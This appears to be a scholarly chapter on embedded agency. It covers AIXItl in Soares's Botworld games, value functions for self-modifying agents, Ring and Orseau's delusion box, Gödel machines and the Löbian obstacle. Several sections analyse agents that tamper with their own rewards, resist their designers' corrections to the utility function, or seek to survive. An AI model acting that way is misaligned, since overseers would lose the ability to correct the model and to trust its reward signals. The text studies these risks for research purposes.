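The game uses two squares and lasts five steps. The player's robot, Rob (not the Rob B of Bensinger's dialogue), starts in the left square, which is its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right square with cargo worth $100 and enough shields to stop Rob from destroying it in time. Omega is willing to swap, as long as it can be certain that Rob will drop its own cargo in step 3. A successful game goes like this:

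| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Waits |
| 2 | Waits, with its registers in order | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 cargo | Can lift the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Moves left | |

Omega could try to predict Rob by simulating it, but that would be hopeless if Rob were running something as large as AIXItl. Omega's own program has only four states. It looks at the first eight registers of Rob's machine and checks that they fit a fixed pattern. Registers 0 to 2 have their usual jobs, and the other five must contain the following:

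| Register | Required contents |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command "Drop 0", which drops the first item Rob is carrying |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | Code that copies register 4 into register 2, then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that can run any other code when it ends |

A wait loop is code that repeats until register 2 is empty. Botworld empties register 2 once per step, so the loop makes the program wait until the next step begins.

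When Omega inspects Rob in step 2, Rob's program is in the first wait loop. Rob's machine then runs, the loop ends, and the code from register 6 puts "Drop 0" into register 2. The second wait loop prevents the program from changing this command before step 3. Rob's next command is therefore already settled at the inspection, and Omega can confirm this from a few lines of code without knowing what the rest of the machine does.

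Rob can match the pattern and still go back to running something as complicated as AIXItl after step 3, because register 7 can pass control to any program stored further along. Rob only has to commit itself for one step, in a form that Omega can check. Omega will reject some robots that would have kept the bargain, because their code doesn't match the pattern. Soares accepts these errors because the check only has to exclude robots that might cheat.

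### Why the short program wins and AIXItl doesn't

A winning program needs little more than the pattern. It moves right, fills the registers, waits, drops its cargo, picks up Omega's and goes home. *Exploring Botworld* points readers to one in the file Ideal.ct, and the game's code plays that program against Omega twice in a row. The program only carries out a fixed strategy that its author worked out beforehand, and Soares doesn't claim that it is intelligent. He wants to know whether a general learner could discover the strategy.

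AIXItl can't be expected to win on its first attempt, so Soares lets it play any number of games and preserves Rob's memory between them. He connects AIXItl's input channel to register 1 and its output channel to register 2. AIXItl's reward is the value of the cargo in the left square if Rob is there at the end of a game, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose AIXItl has played thousands of games, and one of its candidate programs proposes exactly the commands in the first table. AIXItl follows this candidate, so Rob moves right and waits. Omega inspects the first eight registers and finds parts of AIXItl where the pattern should be, so Omega keeps its cargo and Rob can take home at most $1.

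AIXItl can follow a different candidate in each cycle, but this doesn't change the program that Omega inspects, even if one candidate is an exact copy of the winning program. AIXItl runs its candidates separately and copies only the chosen action into register 2, so the outer loop, which is what Omega inspects, never changes.

A programmer could not arrange AIXItl's code to fit the pattern, because the two specifications conflict. The pattern fixes Rob's command for step 3 before that step begins, regardless of what the candidates propose. AIXItl has to run its candidates in every cycle and take the action with the highest claimed value. A machine that passed the inspection would therefore not be running AIXItl during step 3, even if it ran AIXItl before and after.

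Training doesn't help either, although it may make AIXItl's predictions perfectly accurate. One commenter discussing a similar game expected AIXI to discard each hypothesis that failed until only correct ones were left, and that may well happen here. The surviving hypotheses would predict that Omega never trades, which is true whenever Rob runs AIXItl. Soares allows Rob to read Omega's code, so a candidate might work out which registers would satisfy Omega. But AIXItl's action is a single command, and no command fills those registers. The best AIXItl can do is bring home its own $1 each time.

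Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same value in the tape model, but in this game one can earn $100 and the other $1, because Omega responds to the code as well as the commands. Theorem 14 still holds, since it compares only claims within the tape model. But Hutter's looser statement that AIXItl is superior to every other agent within its limits is false for machines that are part of their environment.

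Soares says that the uncomputable AIXI would also fail if Botworld were uncomputable and Rob could run AIXI. A commenter objected that AIXI has no source code to modify, because no program computes it. The objection doesn't apply to AIXItl, which has a program for Omega to read.

Anyone can check that the short program wins by running it, but the claim that AIXItl loses rests on AIXItl's definition, because nobody can run an AIXItl of any useful size. Soares reasoned informally from that definition and proved no theorem about embodied agents in general. Wyeth later looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and didn't find one. He and Hutter then investigated the question and obtained both positive and negative results.

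### The HeatingUp game

Real trading partners rarely demand to see particular code in particular registers, so Soares added a second game, HeatingUp, in which nobody reads code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 for each | 1 for each |
| Rob exploits | 3 for Rob, 0 for Omega | 1 for each |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long calculation, which heats up Rob's machine. Omega can measure the temperature, so a cautious Omega might defect whenever the machine gets hot and cooperate otherwise. Against this Omega, Rob should cooperate without thinking hard about it, which earns Rob 2.

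AIXItl can't do that. In every cycle it runs all its candidate programs, each for up to t steps, however easy the decision is. A candidate may need only one step to propose cooperating, but it can't make AIXItl skip the other candidates. So in every round Rob gets hot, Omega defects, and AIXItl earns 1, half of what a program that simply always cooperated would earn.

One commenter suggested that Rob could get hot on purpose. If it did heavy calculations in every round but usually cooperated, Omega could no longer learn anything from its temperature. If Rob cooperated in a fraction q of the rounds, Omega would average 2q per round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so it would earn more by cooperating whenever q was more than one half. AIXItl is always hot, so it might do well against an Omega that noticed that cooperating earned more, provided AIXItl learned that too much exploitation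 would make Omega defect again. But that would be a different game. Soares's Omega defects against any hot machine, so getting hot on purpose would not work against it.

In their description of Botworld, Soares and Fallenstein thought that a computer's waste heat always affects its environment, but usually too unpredictably for an agent to gain anything by choosing the pattern of heat carefully. In HeatingUp, however, Omega only has to tell whether the machine is busy or idle, which an electricity meter could also do.

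AIXItl's difficulty in this game also depends on neither of its two actions affecting the heat from its computation. If Rob had a fan, AIXItl could learn that switching it on makes Omega cooperate. It could use this ordinary connection between an action and a percept without representing the hot machine as its own.

### Is the test fair?

For any agent, someone can invent a situation that punishes that agent in particular, as Leike and Hutter did with their adversarial environment. Soares denies that the Precommitment game is such a situation, and he has a good case, because Omega will trade with any program that makes a commitment in the required form.

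A more serious objection is that the game tests which options an agent has rather than how well it thinks. One commenter said that a person would fail too, because nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands by willpower. They wanted an example in which AIXItl has the right option but isn't intelligent enough to choose it. Soares replied that an ability can matter even if humans lack it, and that an ideal agent should be able to win at HeatingUp. Another commenter doubted that people would fail at HeatingUp, since they can get into a bath of ice water or take a sedative.

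The objection is right about what the game measures. AIXItl doesn't misjudge any of the seven commands. It can't win because its definition lets it choose only a single output and leaves every other effect of the computation fixed. Rob's hardware isn't the obstacle, since its register machine can write to every register and the short program wins on the same machine.

This also limits how far the result extends. An AIXItl can still commit itself through objects in its environment, such as a deposit that it will lose if it cheats. Botworld even lets it write the programs of the robots it builds, since the build command that Soares provides includes a new robot's whole starting memory. AIXItl cannot write the program of the robot it runs on, but in a longer game with spare parts in the square, it could build a second robot with the registers that Omega wants and let that robot do the trading.

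### An AIXItl outside the grid

Suppose AIXItl ran on a computer outside Botworld, its action in each cycle were a complete program for Rob to run for one game, and its percept were the result. This AIXItl could win, because it would choose the contents of Rob's registers as an ordinary action. It would need many games to find out what Omega wants, but nothing in its definition would prevent it from doing so.

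Soares agrees that AIXItl fails only when it runs on a machine inside the environment. He says this is his point, because any agent that people build will run on such a machine.

Soares notes that the intelligence measure proposed by Legg and Hutter relies on the same separation between agent and environment as the tape model. The measure is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight for the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score. One could argue that it was never meant to be built and serves only as a yardstick, an imaginary agent outside the world to compare with real agents inside it. But the measure scores a policy, so it gives the same score to the program that earns $100 and to another program that issues the same commands and earns $1. Soares thought that someone might be able to adapt the measure to embodied agents, but found it unclear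 how to do this in general.

### Wiring the output to the program

Soares argues that the obvious fix, connecting AIXItl's output to Rob's program registers, might not leave Rob running AIXItl. AIXItl's action would be a set of register contents, which the machine would copy into its own memory. The first action could overwrite the outer loop, and Rob would then run whatever the winning candidate wrote there.

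The theorems about AIXItl then no longer apply. AIXI's predictions improve with experience because the same rule keeps updating the same mixture. Soares writes that if an agent can replace its program, nobody can even be sure that the new program will model its environment. The candidates' claims also lose their meaning, since V(p, h) assumes that p stays in place until the horizon. A candidate could have a proof of VA(p), make the highest claim and propose an action that deletes every candidate, including itself. The proof would still be correct, but the future it describes could no longer happen.

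A commenter disputed that the rewired machine would be a different agent. The commenter argued that every robot has a part that runs AIXItl and a "router" that turns its output into physical events. Botworld's router happens to send the output to register 2, and sending it to the program registers instead would change only the router. A router that couldn't perform "move right" would also make the game unwinnable for any program. Soares replied that he meant his statement literally, since after the first step the machine may no longer follow AIXItl's definition, whatever the wiring is called.

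Mennen agreed that it would be AIXItl for at least one step but doubted that it would be useful afterwards. It starts with no good model of self-modification, so its first changes to its memory would be close to random, and the successor would almost certainly do nothing worthwhile. In the Botworld code that Soares published, a machine that reaches an invalid instruction loses the contents of all its registers. The robot then has no program left to learn from the mistake and stands idle until the end of the game.

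Mennen added that every agent without detailed prior knowledge of its environment has this problem. In his view, the short program wins because somebody who knew the rules wrote it, not because it avoids Cartesian dualism. A learner could win only if self-modification were hard enough that the learner wouldn't accidentally destroy itself before it understood what it was doing.

Mennen's argument weakens the comparison between AIXItl and the short program, but it doesn't show that AIXItl would win. AIXItl can neither damage its own program nor win if its output goes to register 2. Sending the output to the program registers would make winning possible, but AIXItl would probably wreck its program first. Soares thought careful training might produce a variant that acts like AIXItl most of the time and still learns to beat Omega, though he didn't know how to do this or whether it was possible.

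### Restoring AIXItl from a backup

Another commenter proposed a way to give AIXItl control of the registers without letting it destroy itself. Rob's machine would run a "virtual" AIXItl, which has no direct connection to registers 1 and 2, and repeat four steps:

1. Give the virtual AIXItl the machine's current state as its percept.
2. Take its action, which is a new program for the whole machine.
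3. Save a backup of the current state where the new program can't reach it.
4. Replace everything except the backup with the new program and run it.

AIXItl is always restored from the backup, because it must write its programs in a language in which every program finishes, and the machine ends each program with an instruction to reload the backup.

For AIXItl, this is an ordinary cycle of action and percept in which it sends out a configuration for a robot and later receives the resulting configuration. It has no information that the robot it is programming also runs AIXItl. A bad program loses one game but doesn't destroy AIXItl, so AIXItl can learn by trial and error.

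This scheme could win the Precommitment game. AIXItl's action would be a program much like the short one, which moves right, sets up the registers, makes the trade and goes home. The backup can sit in a register after the first eight, where Omega doesn't look, and register 7 may pass control to the code that leads back to it. The programmer would have to add Omega's wait loop to the language as a building block, since a language in which every program finishes doesn't normally allow loops without a fixed limit. Soares's claim that no AIXItl can win therefore holds for the direct wiring he describes, with the output channel in register 2, but not for every machine that runs an AIXItl inside it.

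The backup also makes the candidates' claims meaningful again. As long as the reload works, the same outer loop returns with the same candidates after every action, so V(p, h) again describes something that can happen. The backup makes the tape model approximately true by giving AIXItl a protected compartment inside the machine.

It might even help with HeatingUp. While Rob runs the program that AIXItl wrote, AIXItl itself is only stored data and does no computing. If a whole round took place then, Rob could stay cool and earn 2. But AIXItl still couldn't shorten its own deliberation between rounds, and an Omega that measured the temperature during that deliberation would keep defecting.

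The commenter listed problems that the scheme leaves unsolved. AIXItl still doesn't understand that it can die. It has no control over the backup, and something in the environment might interfere with the saving or reloading. Soares had said that AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect its memory from a cosmic ray, and it would have no more reason to protect its backup, unless damage to the backup happened to lower its rewards while it could still learn from them.

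An Omega could also object to the backup itself, for example by requiring the backup register to be empty. The commenter suggested letting AIXItl's programs handle saving and restoring themselves, with automatic checks that the restoration works. AIXItl could then move the backup to a hard drive whenever Omega wanted the register empty.

That wouldn't be enough for a harsher game, which Soares had sketched earlier in the discussion of Botworld. The robot in the right square carries a valuable item and will take it to the player's home only if the visitor's machine contains exactly the smallest program that never takes any action. A backup in any register would break this condition. The player could keep a backup on a hard drive instead, but a program that never acts would never reload it.

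## How an agent can evaluate changes to its own program

If AIXItl's output went to the registers that hold its program, AIXItl could install a replacement but would have no good way to judge it. V(p, h) assumes that p will choose every later action, so a useful replacement and a fatal one can have the same value. An agent that can change its own program needs a value function (a rule for calculating how good an action is) that accounts for which program will act after the change. If the change also affects the agent's goals, the value function must specify whether the old goals or the new ones determine how good the result is.

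### Who acts next, and by whose standard

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Hutter, studied both questions in a model much like AIXI's. Each action in their model has two parts. The first is an ordinary action in the world, and the second names the policy that will choose the next action or, in a variant of the model, the utility function that the agent will pursue from then on. To change nothing, the agent names its current policy or utility function again. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. For a reward-seeking agent, that number is the latest reward.

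The model uses names because not every policy can be part of an action. Policies map histories to actions, so if actions could contain every policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. A name might be the text of a computer program, and some policies have no name.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent install anything it can name, at any time. Real machines would change themselves in clumsier ways. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer. Both count as self-modification here because they change the machine's future policy. Ordinary learning doesn't count, since a program that updates its estimates still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. By this definition, AIXItl doesn't modify itself when it switches from one candidate program to another.

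Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. Write p for the policy under evaluation and p_new for the policy that the action installs. The utility functions before and after the action are u_old and u_new:

    hedonistic:  Q = expected value of  u_new(history up to e_k) + γ · V(p)
    ignorant:    Q = expected value of  u_old(history up to e_k) + γ · V(p)
    realistic:   Q = expected value of  u_old(history up to e_k) + γ · V(p_new)

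V applies the same rule to the next cycle, and the discount factor γ makes later utility count for less. The calculation uses the same u_old throughout, whereas u_new is whichever function the agent has installed by then.

In a small example, a robot sorts parcels and lives for three cycles. Its original utility function gives 0.6 to a cycle in which it sorts and 0 to a cycle in which it stands idle. In cycle 1 the robot sorts, and for the only time in its life it can also change itself. It can overwrite its policy with one that stands idle, or install a utility function that gives 1 to everything. The second change would leave it no reason to sort, so suppose that it would then stand idle too. Without discounting, the values are:

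| Change in cycle 1 | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Policy that stands idle | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Utility function that always gives 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, the hedonistic value is 1 + 1 + 1 because the new utility function is used to score all three cycles. The ignorant value is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6, on the assumption that the robot will keep following its original policy of sorting. The realistic value is 0.6 + 0 + 0, which is what the robot would achieve as measured by its original utility function.

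A hedonistic robot therefore installs the new utility function, and a realistic one does not modify itself. An ignorant robot is indifferent, so a small gain is enough to make it choose a harmful change. If overwriting the policy also earned 0.1 in cycle 1, the ignorant value of doing so would be 1.9, so the robot would overwrite it and achieve 0.7.

AIXI uses the ignorant value function. Everitt and colleagues write that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant. AIXI's formula fits their definition because it adds up rewards by a fixed rule and assumes that the same policy will choose every later action. AIXItl's V(p, h) is ignorant too. It ignores even the switches that AIXItl makes between candidates, as in the gemstone example.

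### What the three theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it change its utility function by typing a command. After typing the command, the agent only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, it ends up caring only about survival.

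The theorem about ignorant agents generalises the tie in the robot example. If two policies take the same actions in the world but install different successors, they have the same ignorant value. An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent between damaging itself and leaving itself intact.

Realistic agents do better, because if the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy the agent later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is about to install a policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so this policy has a lower expected utility than the original. The agent could have kept the original, so installing the worse policy can't have been optimal. The same reasoning applies in each later cycle.

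This allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that computes the same actions faster. It also allows an installed policy to contain terrible instructions for situations the agent will never reach.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals, because a future self that shares a goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an intelligent agent will do this only if it foresees how a modification will affect its later actions and judges the result by its current utility function. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true for agents that can't foresee the effects of a modification, so it offers little protection.

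The theorem about realistic agents depends on assumptions that an embodied AIXItl may not satisfy. One is that percepts and utilities depend only on the agent's ordinary actions, not on how it has changed itself. Omega violates this assumption in the Precommitment game by inspecting Rob's registers, which gives a realistic agent a reason to modify itself. Another is that the agent knows which of its actions change its program, and how. AIXItl doesn't know this, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could learn it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) adds that an agent can modify itself indirectly, for example by influencing its operator. It also questions whether embedded agents have the same incentive to keep their utility functions.

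Even where the theorem applies, its result can be unwelcome to the agent's designers. If they made a mistake in the utility function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent will want to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration they built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

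### Agents whose code the environment can rewrite

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already studied AIXI-like agents that can lose their programs. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read the agent's code but not write to it. The agent could still change its own code so badly that it no longer maximised its utility, which made it mortal in a sense. The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), built on this work.

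In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also write the agent's code. Each action includes a proposal for the agent's next program. The environment then returns a program, which may differ from the one proposed, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. When the agent evaluates an action, it assumes that the returned program will choose the next action. Everitt and colleagues later called this rule realistic, and they credit Orseau and Ring with an equivalent version.

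Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's input. As part of its action, the agent can program the box to replace its percepts with others. Ring and Orseau first consider which of four agents would use the box, then what happens when the environment can also rewrite the agents' code.

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box | When its code is at risk |
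|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Gives itself the maximum reward | Can behave exactly like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its percepts, preferably soon | Fakes the percepts | May first look for a safe place, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its percepts | Makes the percepts predictable | Tries to survive, but the box blinds it to threats |
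| Knowledge-seeking | Environment programs ruled out | Doesn't use it consistently | Protects its code in order to keep learning |

The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. If the agent's average reward without the box is r, it will use the box if it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, and it may do so at a lower probability. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

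Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They consider a special case in which the reinforcement-learning agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original code uses the box to get a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the simpleton gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is the original, so the two agents have the same utility function. The argument assumes the agent already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour.

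All four agents have a reason to preserve their code, but only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps doing what its designers intended. The theorem about realistic agents wouldn't help the reinforcement-learning agent, because the box changes the percepts that go into the utility function without changing the function itself. The agent could therefore keep its program intact and use it to protect a fake reward.

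A survival agent can also be too cautious. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one cycle whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. The agent will eventually stop taking action 0 for good, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

None of these results comes from an experiment, and the agents are incomputable. Ring and Orseau deliberately present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Everitt and colleagues prove theorems, but about equally idealised agents.

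### The Gödel machine

AIXItl searches for proofs about its candidate programs but not about the loop that runs them. Schmidhuber (2003) removed this restriction in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher that works alongside the solver. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, any assumptions about the environment and all of the machine's initial software, including the searcher. The software can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

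The searcher looks for a piece of code, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog, together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it:

    utility of running switchprog at time t_1 > utility of carrying on unchanged at time t_1

Utility here usually means the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, after accounting for the resources used by all its computing, including the proof search. The time t_1 lies slightly in the future because the machine needs a moment to check the theorem. The machine then runs switchprog, which may overwrite the problem solver, the searcher, the axioms or the utility function. A new utility function must be provably better according to the old one, so the Gödel machine evaluates changes in the realistic way.

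If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now, even for a small improvement, is better than waiting for a bigger one. Schmidhuber calls this result the Global Optimality Theorem, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent.

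A Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its initial problem solver. Suppose that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward every time. AIXItl by itself would earn nothing during its enormous setup phase, which it has no means of cutting short. In a Gödel machine with suitable axioms, there would be a short proof that interrupting the setup to start pressing the lever brings more reward than continuing it.

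A Gödel machine can also count benefits that V(p, h) leaves out. Schmidhuber imagines one with a 100-year life that proves it will get more total reward if it spends ten years building faster hardware. The machine can justify a change without proving exact values. To double the speed of a subroutine, for example, it only has to prove that the gain exceeds the time it takes to install the change.

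A Gödel machine misses any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, no target theorem has a proof. In other cases, the difficulty of the proofs depends on the task and the axioms, and he doesn't work out an example of realistic size. Requiring proofs also wouldn't stop the machine from falsifying its own rewards. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use the delusion box too.

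### Trusting a successor that uses the same proof system

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for any agent that decides by proof and wants to install a successor that does the same. Fallenstein and Soares explain it with a simple agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They treat the agent's future versions as part of the environment, as Orseau and Ring did in a 2012 model.

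The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof, in some formal system T, that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggestion if the proof is correct, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent is expected to do at least as well as its default.

Suppose now that the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design, which also uses T. The agent can't predict each of the successor's choices, so it needs a general argument:

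1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can prove step 1 from the successor's code, but it would also have to prove step 2 in T. If whatever T proves is true, then T never proves that 0 = 1, so T is consistent. However, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

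By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T proves S. An agent that could use step 2 could therefore prove that any possible action, including a disastrous one, is at least as good as the successor's default. Without step 2, the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite that leaves its design unchanged. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

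Fallenstein and Soares give another example of why the agent shouldn't simply assume step 2. An agent has to press a button once, at any time. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. The button will get pressed either way, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs can't complete the argument, so it presses the button immediately.

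A proof-based agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T_0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T_1 adds the assumption that whatever T_0 proves is true, T_2 adds the same assumption about T_1, and so on. An agent that uses T_7 can install a successor that uses T_6, but after seven such rewrites it reaches T_0 and has no weaker system in the sequence to use next.

Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which each system trusts the next and the numbers increase, so the rewrites never have to stop. This works only for statements that a computer could check one time step at a time, such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

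They argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that another one using the same axioms would be trustworthy. The right-hand side of the target theorem is also a problem, because a machine that carries on unchanged will act on whatever its searcher proves later. If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could prove anything, and by luck it might install the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switchprog is strictly better.

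This objection doesn't affect Schmidhuber's lever example, because a machine that presses the lever now gets the maximum reward from then on. Even with good luck, it could not recover the reward it would lose by waiting. Most useful rewrites don't guarantee the maximum reward. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds for them, but the machine may never find a proof to which the theorem applies.

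### Why AIXItl's outer loop avoids the obstacle

AIXItl also relies on proofs. Hutter has to trust the formal system, but the outer loop doesn't have to prove anything about that system or show that a successor's proofs are sound. Fallenstein and Soares observe that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility. AIXItl likewise takes its outer loop as given, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle only because it never considers replacing that loop.

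The problem can still arise for a candidate program that justifies each of its claims by finding a proof in the same formal system that AIXItl uses. A proof of VA(p) for this candidate would generally have to show that the system never proves a false claim of this kind, which the system can't prove about itself. Step 1 would then exclude the candidate. A candidate can avoid the difficulty by using a weaker system, or by just adding up the weights of environment programs it has run.

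### Later work on trust

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the phrase "tiling itself" for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Researchers want to know which properties survive this process. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents would trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues still suffers from the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as systems based on proofs.

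*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some positive results, which it describes as mathematical sketches. The agents in the paper maximise expected utility and follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which means that each agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current observation.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses an entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, which rules out cases where someone rewards or punishes an agent for its code. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single decision, so it never faces the original problem of trusting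 a later self whose choices it can't predict.

An earlier version of the theory chooses each action separately. This is more realistic, but the agent can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red as well.

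An agent with this weakness has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that it won't want to, but only by assuming that no such coordination problems occur. They criticise their own proof for this, because the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the quality of its decisions.

Programmers who build agents that edit their own code have replaced proofs with tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that produce a growing tree of modified versions of themselves. The usual method is to build on the versions that score highest on software engineering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues identify a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further self-improvement. A target theorem would have to account for that potential, because it compares the consequences of a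 rewrite over the rest of the machine's life, whereas a benchmark measures only how well the new version performs now.

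## Universal agents that model their own actions

The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues foresee the effects of self-modification, but even they are only partly inside their world. A computer outside the environment runs their policy, and the environment receives their actions as free input, as it does from AIXItl. Several researchers have tried to rebuild AIXI without this separation. Some moved the agent's program into the environment, and others had the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Unlike AIXItl, none of their agents has a fixed limit on computing time per cycle.

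### The agent as bits on the environment's tape

Orseau and Ring proposed the most radical model in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Their 2011 agents still ran on a computer outside the environment. In the 2012 model, the environment stores the agent's code and memory and does all its computing.

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment reads and writes this tape like any other working memory. The model has no separate channels for actions and percepts, because whatever the environment writes on the agent's tape can serve as a percept. If p_k stands for the contents of the agent's tape in cycle k, the value of a sequence of contents is

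    V(p_1 … p_{k-1}) = sum over p_k of  ρ(p_k | p_1 … p_{k-1}) · [γ_k · u(p_1 … p_k) + V(p_1 … p_k)]

Here ρ is the environment, or the best available beliefs about it. The utility function u scores what happens to the tape, and γ_k is the weight of cycle k. The best agent is the initial program p_1 of at most l bits that has the highest value.

Unlike AIXI's formula, which has a maximum over actions in every future cycle, this one has a single maximum, over p_1, because the environment's laws determine everything that happens afterwards. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write p_1 make a genuine choice, and the programmers are also part of the environment.

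The model needs no time limit t, since the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The length limit l applies only to the initial program, which may grow or shrink later. In one example, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and the agent is a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

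This way of scoring agents gives the right answer in Soares's Precommitment game. If ρ describes the game and u is the value of the cargo Rob brings home, the short program has a value of 100 and AIXItl has a value of at most 1. The formula gives them different values because it scores the bits in Rob's registers, which Omega inspects, as well as the commands they produce. In HeatingUp, it would also lower a program's score for the heat its own computation produces.

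Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded in an environment, but object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The 2012 paper gives good grounds for this objection, because it defines the best p_1 but proves no theorem about how that program would behave. The program might learn and plan, or it might be a fixed routine that happens to suit ρ. Orseau and Ring expect it to deal with self-reference to whatever extent is best for its environment, which is true by definition but doesn't help anyone write it.

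They also acknowledge that people know far too little about ρ, the universe they live in. If ρ is a universal mixture, no computer can calculate the values needed to find p_1. The best program would be an ordinary string of bits that runs on real hardware, but the model doesn't provide a method for finding it. Hutter's nine steps do, but under the assumption that the agent's computer is outside the world.

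### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's planning and enlarges its set of hypotheses to include the agent itself. No program computes AIXI, so an AIXI that meets another AIXI has no true hypothesis about it. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied a similar problem in game theory, where players learn about each other by updating their beliefs. The players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

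*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies in which every player can have the others' real strategies among its hypotheses. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy cooperates until some round or until another player defects, then defects permanently. Every player can consider the others' real strategies because the best reply is always another strategy of the same kind, whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces.

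Larger classes usually lack this property. A player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about all the strategies in the class, and may itself lie outside the class. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best strategy, which may now be missing too. The class has to be large enough from the start to contain the best responses to beliefs about its own strategies.

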